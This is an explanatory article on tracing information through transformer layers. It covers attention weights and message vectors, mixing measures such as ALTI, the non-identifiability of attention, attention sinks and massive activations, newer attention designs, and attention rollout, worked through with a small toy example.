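# Tracing information through transformer layers with attention weights and representational similarity

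## How a transformer moves and changes information

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text. It keeps one vector of numbers for each item and updates these vectors over many layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for large language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions. Attention computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions.

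Attention weights seem to show where information moved, so many researchers have tried to trace it by treating the weights as a graph and following influence along its edges. Other researchers record the vectors at each layer instead and measure how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs (their representational similarity). Both groups want to trace how information gets from the input to the prediction. Vaswani and colleagues listed more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention, and remarked that many parts of their own model seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. To judge how much we can learn from either method, we need to know what happens inside a layer.

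### From text to vectors and back

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a learned vector, its embedding. In the simplest scheme described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model represents token order by adding a second learned vector for each token's position. Other schemes build relative position into attention itself. The model then holds one vector per token, and the vector's length stays the same at every layer. It is 512 numbers in the original transformer and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Below, $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^{(0)}$ is its embedding.

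After the final layer, a language model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. This prediction uses only the last position's hidden state, so any information from earlier tokens that affects it must have reached that position by then.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural even though the word just before it is singular. A model that prefers "are" to "is" must have moved the plural information from "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where it predicts the verb. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, so no information can move between positions. At best, such a model learns which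 token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack", so it could get the verb right here only by luck.

### One attention head, step by step

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and computes its output for token $i$ as follows.

An attention head first multiplies the vector of the receiving token $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the vector of each possible source token $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and by $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The query and keys determine how much information moves from each source token to the receiving token, and the values contain that information.

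The head then compares the query with each key by a dot product and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of these two vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights for one receiver are never negative and sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

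Finally, the head computes the weighted sum of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies it by $W_O$ to return it to the dimension of the hidden state.

Language models of the usual kind add a restriction, the causal mask. They learn by predicting each next token, and the task would be trivial if a position could take information from the tokens after it. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. (Some transformers, such as the BERT family, don't use this mask, and in those every token can receive from both sides.)

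A small example makes this concrete, and it is worth keeping in mind because the same numbers can serve for everything that follows. There are three tokens and one head, with a causal mask, and the weights are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix corresponds to a receiving token and each column to a source token. In the bottom row, token 3 has attention weights of 0.7 on token 1, 0.1 on token 2 and 0.2 on itself, so $r_3 = 0.7v_1 + 0.1v_2 + 0.2v_3$. For convenience, the toy model uses the same matrix in both of its layers. A real model computes new weights in every layer because the hidden states change between layers.

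Where could the bottom row come from? Suppose queries and keys have 64 numbers each, as in the original transformer, and token 3's query has dot products of about 15.6, 0 and 5.5 with the three keys. Division by 8 gives 1.95, 0 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 7, 1 and 2, and those sum to 10. Without the division, the softmax would have put more than 99.99% of the weight on token 1. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling to avoid this sort of saturation, because a softmax that far out has almost no gradient left for training to work with. (If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors make it worse.)

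The top row needs no such calculation because, under a causal mask, the first token can receive information only from itself. Its row is [1, 0, 0] in every head and every layer, whatever the text, so the 1 carries no information about the input.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the matrix $A$ acts only across positions, while the product $W_O W_V$ acts only on the contents of each vector, in the same way at every position. This matters for tracing because $A$ shows where a head takes information from but not what it takes. The message that arrives at the receiver is the weight times the transformed value, so a large weight on a tiny value moves very little.

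### The whole layer

A single head produces one weighted average per receiver, which blurs together the information it combines. Vaswani and colleagues addressed this by running eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own small matrices. In their description, the heads' results are joined end to end and then multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the output matrix and summing the results. The heads in a layer therefore work independently and their outputs add up, so it is possible to discuss the contribution of one head.

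The feed-forward block follows attention. It maps each position's vector linearly to a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result linearly back to the original length. It processes each position separately, using the same parameters. In the original transformer, this block widens vectors from 512 to 2,048 dimensions and has about 2.1 million parameters per layer, while the query, key, value and output matrices of all eight attention heads have about 1 million in total. A graph of attention weights leaves out the feed-forward block's computation.

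Layer normalisation, the remaining piece, shifts and rescales the numbers in each token's vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned gain and offset. Most transformers today normalise the input of each block, while the original design normalised after each addition.

Put together, and with $\mathrm{LN}$ for normalisation and $h$ for the head, one layer of the usual modern kind computes

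$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}\, W_O^{(\ell,h)} W_V^{(\ell,h)}\, \mathrm{LN}\big(x_j^{(\ell-1)}\big)}_{\text{attention: moves information between positions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(u_i^{(\ell)})\big)}_{\text{feed-forward: changes the vector in place}}$$

where $u_i^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of the first two terms, that is, the vector as it stands once attention has added its output. The attention term is the only one in which another token's index appears. Jurafsky and Martin make the same observation about their version of the equations. The labels need one qualification, though: the attention term includes $j = i$, the part a token receives from itself, and that part moves nothing between positions. In the toy matrix it accounts for 0.2 of token 3's attention.

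The first term on the right is the token's old vector, carried over unchanged. Because each block only adds to it, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the output of every block so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel that carries information between all the layers. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, where it stays unless a later block cancels it. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding roughly the negative of what is already there. The residual stream also carries a token's own information up through the model by a path that the attention weights don't show.

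The newest models have begun to depart from this equation. *mHC* (2025) describes the plain residual connection as a fundamental design element of large language models, and then generalises it to several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts the change. In the notation of Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, the update becomes

$$\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{H}_{\text{res}}\,\mathbf{x}_\ell + \mathbf{H}_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,\mathcal{F}_\ell(\mathbf{H}_{\text{pre}}\,\mathbf{x}_\ell)$$

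where $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ now holds several vectors per token (four in the model that they trained), $\mathbf{H}_{\text{pre}}$ merges them into one input for the block $\mathcal{F}_\ell$, $\mathbf{H}_{\text{post}}$ spreads the output back over the streams, and $\mathbf{H}_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with weights whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The old vector no longer passes through untouched. Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't carry over directly.

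*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also changes how information moves between positions. Its upper 20 layers take the keys and values for long-range attention from the output of the lower 20. The information layer 30 receives through long-range attention therefore comes from the source token's state after layer 20. In a graph that links only neighbouring layers, that edge would wrongly start at layer 29.

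### Two views of the same computation

The layer equation can be pictured in two quite different ways, one of which is as a graph. Each token at each layer is a node, and an edge runs from a source in one layer to a receiver in the next. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) makes the correspondence exact. Graph neural networks, which model data such as molecules or social networks, compute a message from each of a node's neighbours, combine the messages, and update the node from its old vector and the combined message. A transformer layer follows the same steps. The message from token $j$ to token $i$ is the attention weight times the value vector, the messages are combined by summing them, and the residual addition, normalisation and feed-forward block together make the update.

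A molecule's graph comes from its bonds, which determine which atoms are neighbours. In Joshi's account, a transformer instead works on a fully connected graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other (or, with a causal mask, of every later one). The list of edges is therefore the same for all texts of a given length and carries no information about any particular one. Whatever structure a sentence has must show up in the attention weights or in the token vectors. The weights are much easier to inspect, because there are only nine per head in the toy case, while each token's hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

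The other way to describe a transformer follows the token vectors and leaves out the edges between them. The model's state after each layer is a table with one row per token, and each layer turns one table into the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) study the residual stream as a system that evolves over layers, as a physical system evolves over time. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples and recorded the last token's vector twice in each of the 32 layers, before attention and before the feed-forward block. This gave 64 successive states of 4,096 numbers for each sample. Individual coordinates correlated above 0.8 between successive states even in the earliest layers, and more strongly in later layers. Attention changed the vector less than the feed-forward block did.

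Some of that continuity probably comes from the equation itself, because each block adds to a vector that is already there. Neighbouring layers will resemble each other unless the additions are large, so high similarity between them is weak evidence about what either layer does. Single coordinates are also hard to compare. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore mostly compare layers by how the representations of different inputs are positioned relative to one another, which a rotation doesn't change.

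### Prediction, dependence and computation

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". We can check this prediction by running the model and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". We can then test which inputs the prediction depends on by changing them. If replacing "keys" with "key" makes the model prefer "is", the prediction depends on that word.

It is harder to determine which steps the model uses to compute the prediction, and the answers to the other two questions don't settle this. In one possible model, a head at "cabinet" gets the plural information directly from "keys". In another, an early layer first moves that information to the word "to", and a later head gets it from there. Both models could give the same probabilities and respond to the swap in the same way. The toy matrix also allows both kinds of route, since information from token 1 can reach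 token 3 directly in either layer or through token 2.

Attention weights might well distinguish those two models, which is a large part of the weights' appeal. But two models could also have identical attention weights while their heads carry different information, or while their feed-forward blocks process what they receive differently. The hidden states might then distinguish the models, but they wouldn't show which of the differences the prediction relies on.

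Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026; a different Joshi) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that recording a model as it runs shows only that some internal quantity is correlated with the output. The two would also be correlated if an earlier layer drove both. Changing that quantity and letting the rest of the model run shows whether the output changes as a result, at least for the prompts and the particular change tested.

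## What an attention weight measures and what a message carries

Attention weights are probably the easiest part of a running transformer to record, but they are easy to overinterpret. A plot of the weights leaves out the vectors they multiply, so it doesn't show how much information passed between tokens. Readers can mistake a weight for that amount because it is a single number for one pair of tokens.

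### The message

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output as a sum of vectors, one from each source token. For a model that normalises the input to each block, the vector that goes from token $j$ to token $i$ is

$$m_{ij} = A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)$$

This vector is the message, and $f(x_j)$ is the source's transformed value. Some models also add a learned bias inside $f$. Training can adjust the matrices that compute the weight without changing those that compute $f$, so a head can give a token a large weight and a tiny transformed value.

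In the toy case, token 3 had attention weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose the three transformed values have lengths 0.1, 3 and 1:

| Source | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Length of message to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The token with 70% of the attention sends the smallest message, and the token with 10% sends the largest. The head's output also depends on the messages' directions, because messages add as vectors. If all three point the same way, the output has length 0.57. If token 2's message points in exactly the opposite direction to the other two, the messages nearly cancel and the output has length 0.03.

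Kobayashi and colleagues tested how badly weights mislead in a trained model by running 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, a 12-layer model from Google. Within a typical head, the lengths of the transformed values varied modestly, with a standard deviation that was 22% of their mean. For ordinary words, the lengths were almost unrelated to the weights (a rank correlation of −0.06). A high weight on an ordinary word therefore usually meant a fairly long message.

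The separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input attracts the most attention, with very large weights from many heads. Its messages were nevertheless small, because its weight and the length of its transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69 and largely cancelled out. Rarer words also had longer transformed values (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights hardly varied with word frequency (0.06). BERT thus plays down common words by giving them shorter transformed values, which the attention weights don't show.

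Machine translation allows an outside check, because people have already marked which German word corresponds to which English one. Each English word was matched to the German word with the highest weight, or to the one with the longest message. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with message lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard word aligner. The weight-based figure had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across five training runs, so the 4.8-point gap between the two methods is not large by comparison, but message lengths also had a lower error rate when averaged over all layers (60.4% against 68.5%).

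### What lies outside the graph

Joshi's comparison with graph neural networks fits best within a single layer. The closest match is the graph attention network, which also weights a node's neighbours with a softmax. Attention differs from general message passing, where a message depends only on the states of the two nodes it connects. The softmax divides by a sum over every visible token, so an attention message also depends on the other tokens. In the toy case, the exponentiated scores behind token 3's weights were 7, 1 and 2. Adding another visible token with an exponentiated score of 10 would halve all three weights, even though the three original tokens had not changed.

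The comparison is less exact across layers, because a molecule keeps the same bonds while a transformer's edges change at every layer. Suppose an early head moves information into "cabinet". This changes the value that "cabinet" passes on, and it also changes its query and key, which can redirect attention in later layers. Someone who follows the weights recorded in a single run sees only the change in the value.

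The nodes also change across layers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how sensitive each hidden state in BERT is to each input token. They took the size of the hidden state's gradient with respect to each input embedding and divided it by the total over all inputs. The median share for a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of hidden states were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

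Even so, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search recovered 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's hidden states. An edge from "keys" to "cabinet" in layer 10 joins two mixtures, so it is risky to read it as one word attending to another, even though each mixture still identifies its word.

Feed-forward blocks are harder to fit into the graph because they apply a nonlinear function to the sum of the old vector and all the messages. Suppose one unit in the block outputs whatever part of its input exceeds 1. Two messages that each add 0.6 produce an output of 0.2 together but nothing separately, so there is no unique way to divide the 0.2 between them, and any method that does so has to choose a rule. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the measurement of vector lengths to these blocks and finds that they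 alter how much the context contributes to a token's state.

### From weights to vectors

The residual stream is easier to include, because it simply adds the token's old vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their decomposition to the whole attention block. BERT normalises after the addition, so they also had to split the normalisation. If $y$ is the complete vector before normalisation, the block's output is

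$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j g_y\Big(\sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j)\Big) + g_y(x_i) + \beta, \qquad g_y(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $m(u)$ is the mean of the entries of $u$, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $y$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gain and offset. The split is exact because every part is divided by the same $s(y)$. But $s(y)$ depends on all the parts, so the split describes one run and doesn't predict what would happen if a message were removed.

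They then added up everything that came from other tokens, and everything that came from the token itself, and compared the lengths of the two sums:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{from token } i \rVert}$$

The average of this mixing ratio depends enormously on what the measure includes:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
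|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Message vectors only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half of the total assigned to the residual stream | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Message vectors and the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Message vectors, the residual stream and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention rollout uses the half-and-half split when it multiplies attention matrices across layers. In these models, the split overstates the mixing in each attention block by a factor of more than two. It also overstates mixing in the toy case. Suppose token 3's old vector has length 0.8 and all the vectors point the same way. Attention weights then give a mixing ratio of 80%, the half-and-half split gives 40%, and the vectors give 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%.

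These percentages seem to conflict with those of Brunner and colleagues, who found that a token's own input accounted for under a third of the total after a single layer. Part of the difference arises because Brunner's measure adds the sizes of the context tokens' gradients, while Kobayashi's adds the vectors first, so that opposing messages cancel. Brunner's measure also covers the feed-forward block. The percentage of a hidden state that comes from context therefore means little unless the calculation is specified.

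Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had two objections to vector lengths. A length says nothing about direction, so a long vector can point away from the output that it supposedly helped to produce. And the usual Euclidean length squares every coordinate, so a few extremely large coordinates can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, scores each source by how close its vector lies to the block's output. Write $T_i(x_j)$ for everything that token $j$ adds to the output $y_i$ (here the vector after normalisation), counting the residual as part of token $i$'s own share. Then

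$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij}\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik}\big)}$$

The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences, which gives extreme coordinates less influence than squaring does.

If we reverse the direction of token 2's message in the toy case and ignore normalisation, the contributions are 0.07, −0.3 and 1.0, and the output is 0.77. The distances from the output are 0.70, 1.07 and 0.23, so the scores before division are 0.07, 0 and 0.54. ALTI gives token 1 about 11%, token 2 nothing and token 3 about 89%. Token 2 would get 22% if the contributions were measured by length.

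Is zero the right answer for token 2? Without its message the output would have been 1.07, while without token 1's message it would have been 0.70. Token 2 changed the result far more than token 1 did, by cancelling something. Since some heads appear to work by deleting information from the residual stream, a score that ignores opposing messages could miss them altogether. (A more direct check, value zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero and recomputes the layer.)

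ALTI nonetheless did well in the paper that introduced it. The paper chained the scores across layers, deleted the highest-scoring words from the input, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On short film reviews with BERT, the average fall was 0.317 for ALTI and 0.223 for the best gradient method. To isolate the effect of measuring closeness instead of length, the paper also compared the two using Euclidean distance for both. The average fall was 0.300 with closeness and 0.134 with length. Deletion leaves broken sentences unlike the training text, so part of the fall may come from the damage itself. The test also evaluates the whole chain of scores, so it can't show that any single message mattered.

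### Different weights, same output

Even with perfect knowledge of a head's output, it may be impossible to work back to the weights. Brunner and colleagues proved this for texts longer than a head's value vectors. In a model whose value vectors have 64 numbers, a head's transformed values all lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. With more than 64 source tokens, some of these vectors must be combinations of the others, so the head can shift weight among them without changing the sum. The requirement that weights sum to 1 uses up one more degree of freedom. For $n$ source tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, the number of independent directions in which the weights can shift is therefore at least

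$$n - d_v - 1$$

which is 935 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough shift leaves them all positive.

In the toy case, different attention weights can give the same output if each value vector has only one number. Suppose the transformed values are 0.1, 3 and 1. The weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give an output of 0.07 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.57. The weights 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49 give 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.49, which is also 0.57, so every later computation would be identical. Yet token 2's message is the largest in the first case and the smallest in the second, so measuring messages doesn't give a unique answer either.

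The head did still compute 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and anyone can record those weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) builds this into a stricter definition, under which alternative weights count only if the head's own computation could have produced them. That seems fair as an account of what the head computed. But people often infer from the recorded weights that the model needed this particular pattern of attention to reach its prediction, and the proof still shows that this doesn't follow.

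Brunner and colleagues also proposed effective attention, which removes the part of each row of weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the one-dimensional toy case, it leaves weights of about 0.006, 0.17 and 0.06, so token 2 has the largest weight. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts got longer. With effective attention, the middle layers no longer showed a peak in attention to the separator.

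Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are awkward to treat as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights do sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues had considered this option but decided against it because it would reintroduce components that don't affect the output.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink. In language models that read left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, surveyed more than 200 studies and defined a sink by two properties together: a token receives a disproportionate amount of attention, and it carries little information. They also give a numerical test, which flags token $j$ when

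$$\sum_i A_{ij} > \tau\, \mu_A$$

where $\mu_A$ is the average of that sum over all tokens. Each receiver's weights sum to 1, so $\mu_A$ is always exactly 1. With the survey's example setting of $\tau = 1{,}000$, the test as written can't flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. It also covers only the first property, so a token that passes could still be sending a great deal.

The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when a head finds nothing relevant. A head may respond to something specific, such as an apostrophe, that is absent at most positions in most texts. In the one-dimensional toy case, suppose the head's output to token 3 should be close to zero, say at most 0.15. Only token 1 has a small transformed value, so the head must give it at least 94% of the weight, and the thickest edge in the attention graph then appears where the head contributes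 almost nothing.

#### Massive activations

In many models, massive activations help explain how one token comes to attract so much attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest number in a middle layer's hidden states was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four activations were this extreme, always in the same two coordinates. They occurred on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, appeared abruptly at layer 2, and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

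When Sun and colleagues set these four activations to zero at layer 2, the model's ability to predict text collapsed, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced each activation with its average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they carry essentially no information about the input text.

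*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how these activations lead to attention sinks. A few early feed-forward blocks enormously amplify the vectors of certain tokens, and the residual stream carries these vectors to later layers. Normalisation then divides each one by its huge size, which leaves a nearly constant vector with only a few coordinates far from zero. These tokens therefore have nearly the same key whatever the text, and heads whose queries align with that key produce a sink.

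In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the amplification to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward block. Once that coordinate passes a certain level, the massive activations appear. So in these models, the attention graph leaves out the component that causes its most prominent edges.

A sink can still send a message. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the combined messages from the sink tokens were nearly the same across receivers and texts, so they act as a constant that the head adds to its output. A measure based on vector lengths would count this constant as a contribution from the first token, although it carries no information about that token. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, which could supply such a constant directly, no massive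 activations formed.

It is less clear whether massive activations cause sinks in general. They appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to massive activations rather than softmax. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which weakening the training signal to the value vectors shrank massive activations but did not remove the sinks. Perhaps the two views explain different things, with softmax creating the need for a position to receive unwanted attention and massive activations being one common way to mark that position.

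#### When a sink is unavoidable

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax transformers need attention sinks for at least one kind of task. In this task, each sequence starts with a token that has no content, and one later position holds a trigger. The model must output the average of all the content up to that point when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

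The argument depends on a head using the same value matrix for every receiver. At a position without the trigger, any weight on ordinary tokens adds their transformed values to the output, so the output can be near zero only if those values are near zero. But at the trigger, the head uses the same values to compute the average, which it can't do if training has made them near zero. Only the starting token's value can be zero without interfering with the average. In a single softmax layer, as the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the starting token must approach 1 at every position without a trigger.

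For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some such position. The models in the proof have no feed-forward blocks, only attention. Ran-Milo also built a solution without a sink, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The task is artificial, but it resembles what one head does in the language model Gemma 7B, which is to respond to apostrophes and otherwise attend to the first token.

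A proof that sinks must exist doesn't say how a given model builds one. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked this out for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. This model adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Every attention score therefore includes the term

$$b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

which depends on the source but not on the receiver. It raises or lowers the score of token $j$ equally for everyone. The first feed-forward block turns GPT-2's learned vector for position 1 into a massive activation. The key matrix and the query bias happen to respond strongly to exactly those coordinates, which makes the term very large for the first token.

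To test this account, they changed one component at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of the text gave to position 1, over layers 4 to 11:

| Change | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
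| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 after the first feed-forward block | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors there instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

More than half of the recorded attention went to position 1, and erasing the word there made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between large activations and large weights, because the matched controls left the sink intact, but it comes from one small model. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component is missing from at least one other architecture that still has sinks, so different models must produce them in different ways.

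#### Gated attention

Letting a head scale down its own output can remove attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies a head's output by a gate, a set of numbers computed from the receiving token's state and often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens showed no attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that removing the sink completely hurts performance, while reducing it moderately helps. The results are compatible if performance depends on the head having some way to contribute little, because the gate replaces the one the sink provided.

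For tracing, the gate solves one problem and adds a new factor. The message becomes

$$m_{ij} = W_O\big(g_i \odot A_{ij} v_j\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gate for receiver $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The weights may now spread over informative tokens while the gate is nearly closed. A researcher who plots them would see a sensible-looking pattern in a head that is sending almost nothing.

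### Models without a complete weight matrix

Many current systems never store the full matrix of attention weights. They use fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which process the scores in small blocks and add up the weighted values as they go. The weights are still well defined, and a researcher can recompute them from the queries and keys, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length. At 100,000 tokens, a single head has about 5 billion weights under the causal mask.

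Linear attention changes what there is to recompute. Instead of keeping every earlier key and value, a layer keeps a summary matrix of fixed size, $S$. In the simplest version, each token adds its value and key to the matrix, and a query reads from it:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad r_i = S_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i} (k_j \cdot q_i)\, v_j$$

The product $k_j \cdot q_i$ acts as an attention weight, but it can be negative and the products don't sum to 1. Versions used in practice also decay or correct old entries as new tokens arrive, so an early token's share depends on what came between it and the receiver. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design from the Kimi team that uses three such layers for every layer of gated softmax attention. In such a model, a graph built from softmax weights alone leaves out three quarters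 of the layers that move information between tokens.

Attention Residuals, also from the Kimi team, alter the other part of the graph, the path by which a token carries its own information upward. In an ordinary residual stream, every earlier block's output enters the next block with a weight of 1. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the new rule, the input to layer $l$ is instead a weighted average over depth:

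$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, \delta_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_{l-1}^{\top}\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\delta_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(q_{l-1}^{\top}\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\delta_j)\big)}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the token's embedding, $\delta_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_{l-1}$ is a learned query, fixed for each layer. RMSNorm rescales a vector without first subtracting its mean. The weights $\alpha$ sum to 1 and differ from token to token. Layer 30 may draw mostly on layer 3 for one token and on layer 29 for the next, so a fixed residual edge between neighbouring layers no longer describes the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model with 80 billion parameters, uses a version that needs fewer resources. It sums the outputs of each group of four transformer blocks and attends to those sums.

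The weights over depth invite the same misreading as the weights over tokens. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, proved a bound for the case in which the mixture must stay close to some reference state. Suppose that one earlier output deviates from this state by at most $b_0$, that all the others deviate by at least $b_1$ in a shared direction, and that the mixture may deviate by at most $\delta$, which is smaller than $b_1$. The weight on the closest output must then be at least

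$$\frac{b_1 - \delta}{b_0 + b_1}$$

With $b_0 = 0.1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 86%. Luo and colleagues also converted LLaMA-3.2-1B to Attention Residuals by further training, and found that its token-level sink on the first position became stronger.

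## Tracing influence through many layers of attention

A message covers only one layer, but a prediction depends on dozens of layers, and information can change position in any of them. In the two-layer toy case, token 1's information can move to token 3 in the second layer, move there in the first layer and stay, or pass through token 2. To score token 1's total influence, a method has to assign each path a strength and then combine the paths. The methods below differ mainly in how they combine paths, which matters a great deal in language models.

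### Rollout, flow and the best single path

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the two standard methods. Both use the same layered graph. They average each layer's attention weights over its heads and assign half of the total to the residual stream, so the matrix of edge weights for layer $\ell$ is

$$W^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I + A^{(\ell)}\big)$$

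where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the toy case, both layers have

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.35 & 0.05 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and sums over all the paths, which is the matrix product $W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}$. From token 1 to token 3, the path that stays at token 1 and then jumps to token 3 contributes 1 × 0.35, the path through token 2 contributes 0.4 × 0.05, and the path that jumps to token 3 and then stays there contributes 0.35 × 0.6. The total is 0.58.

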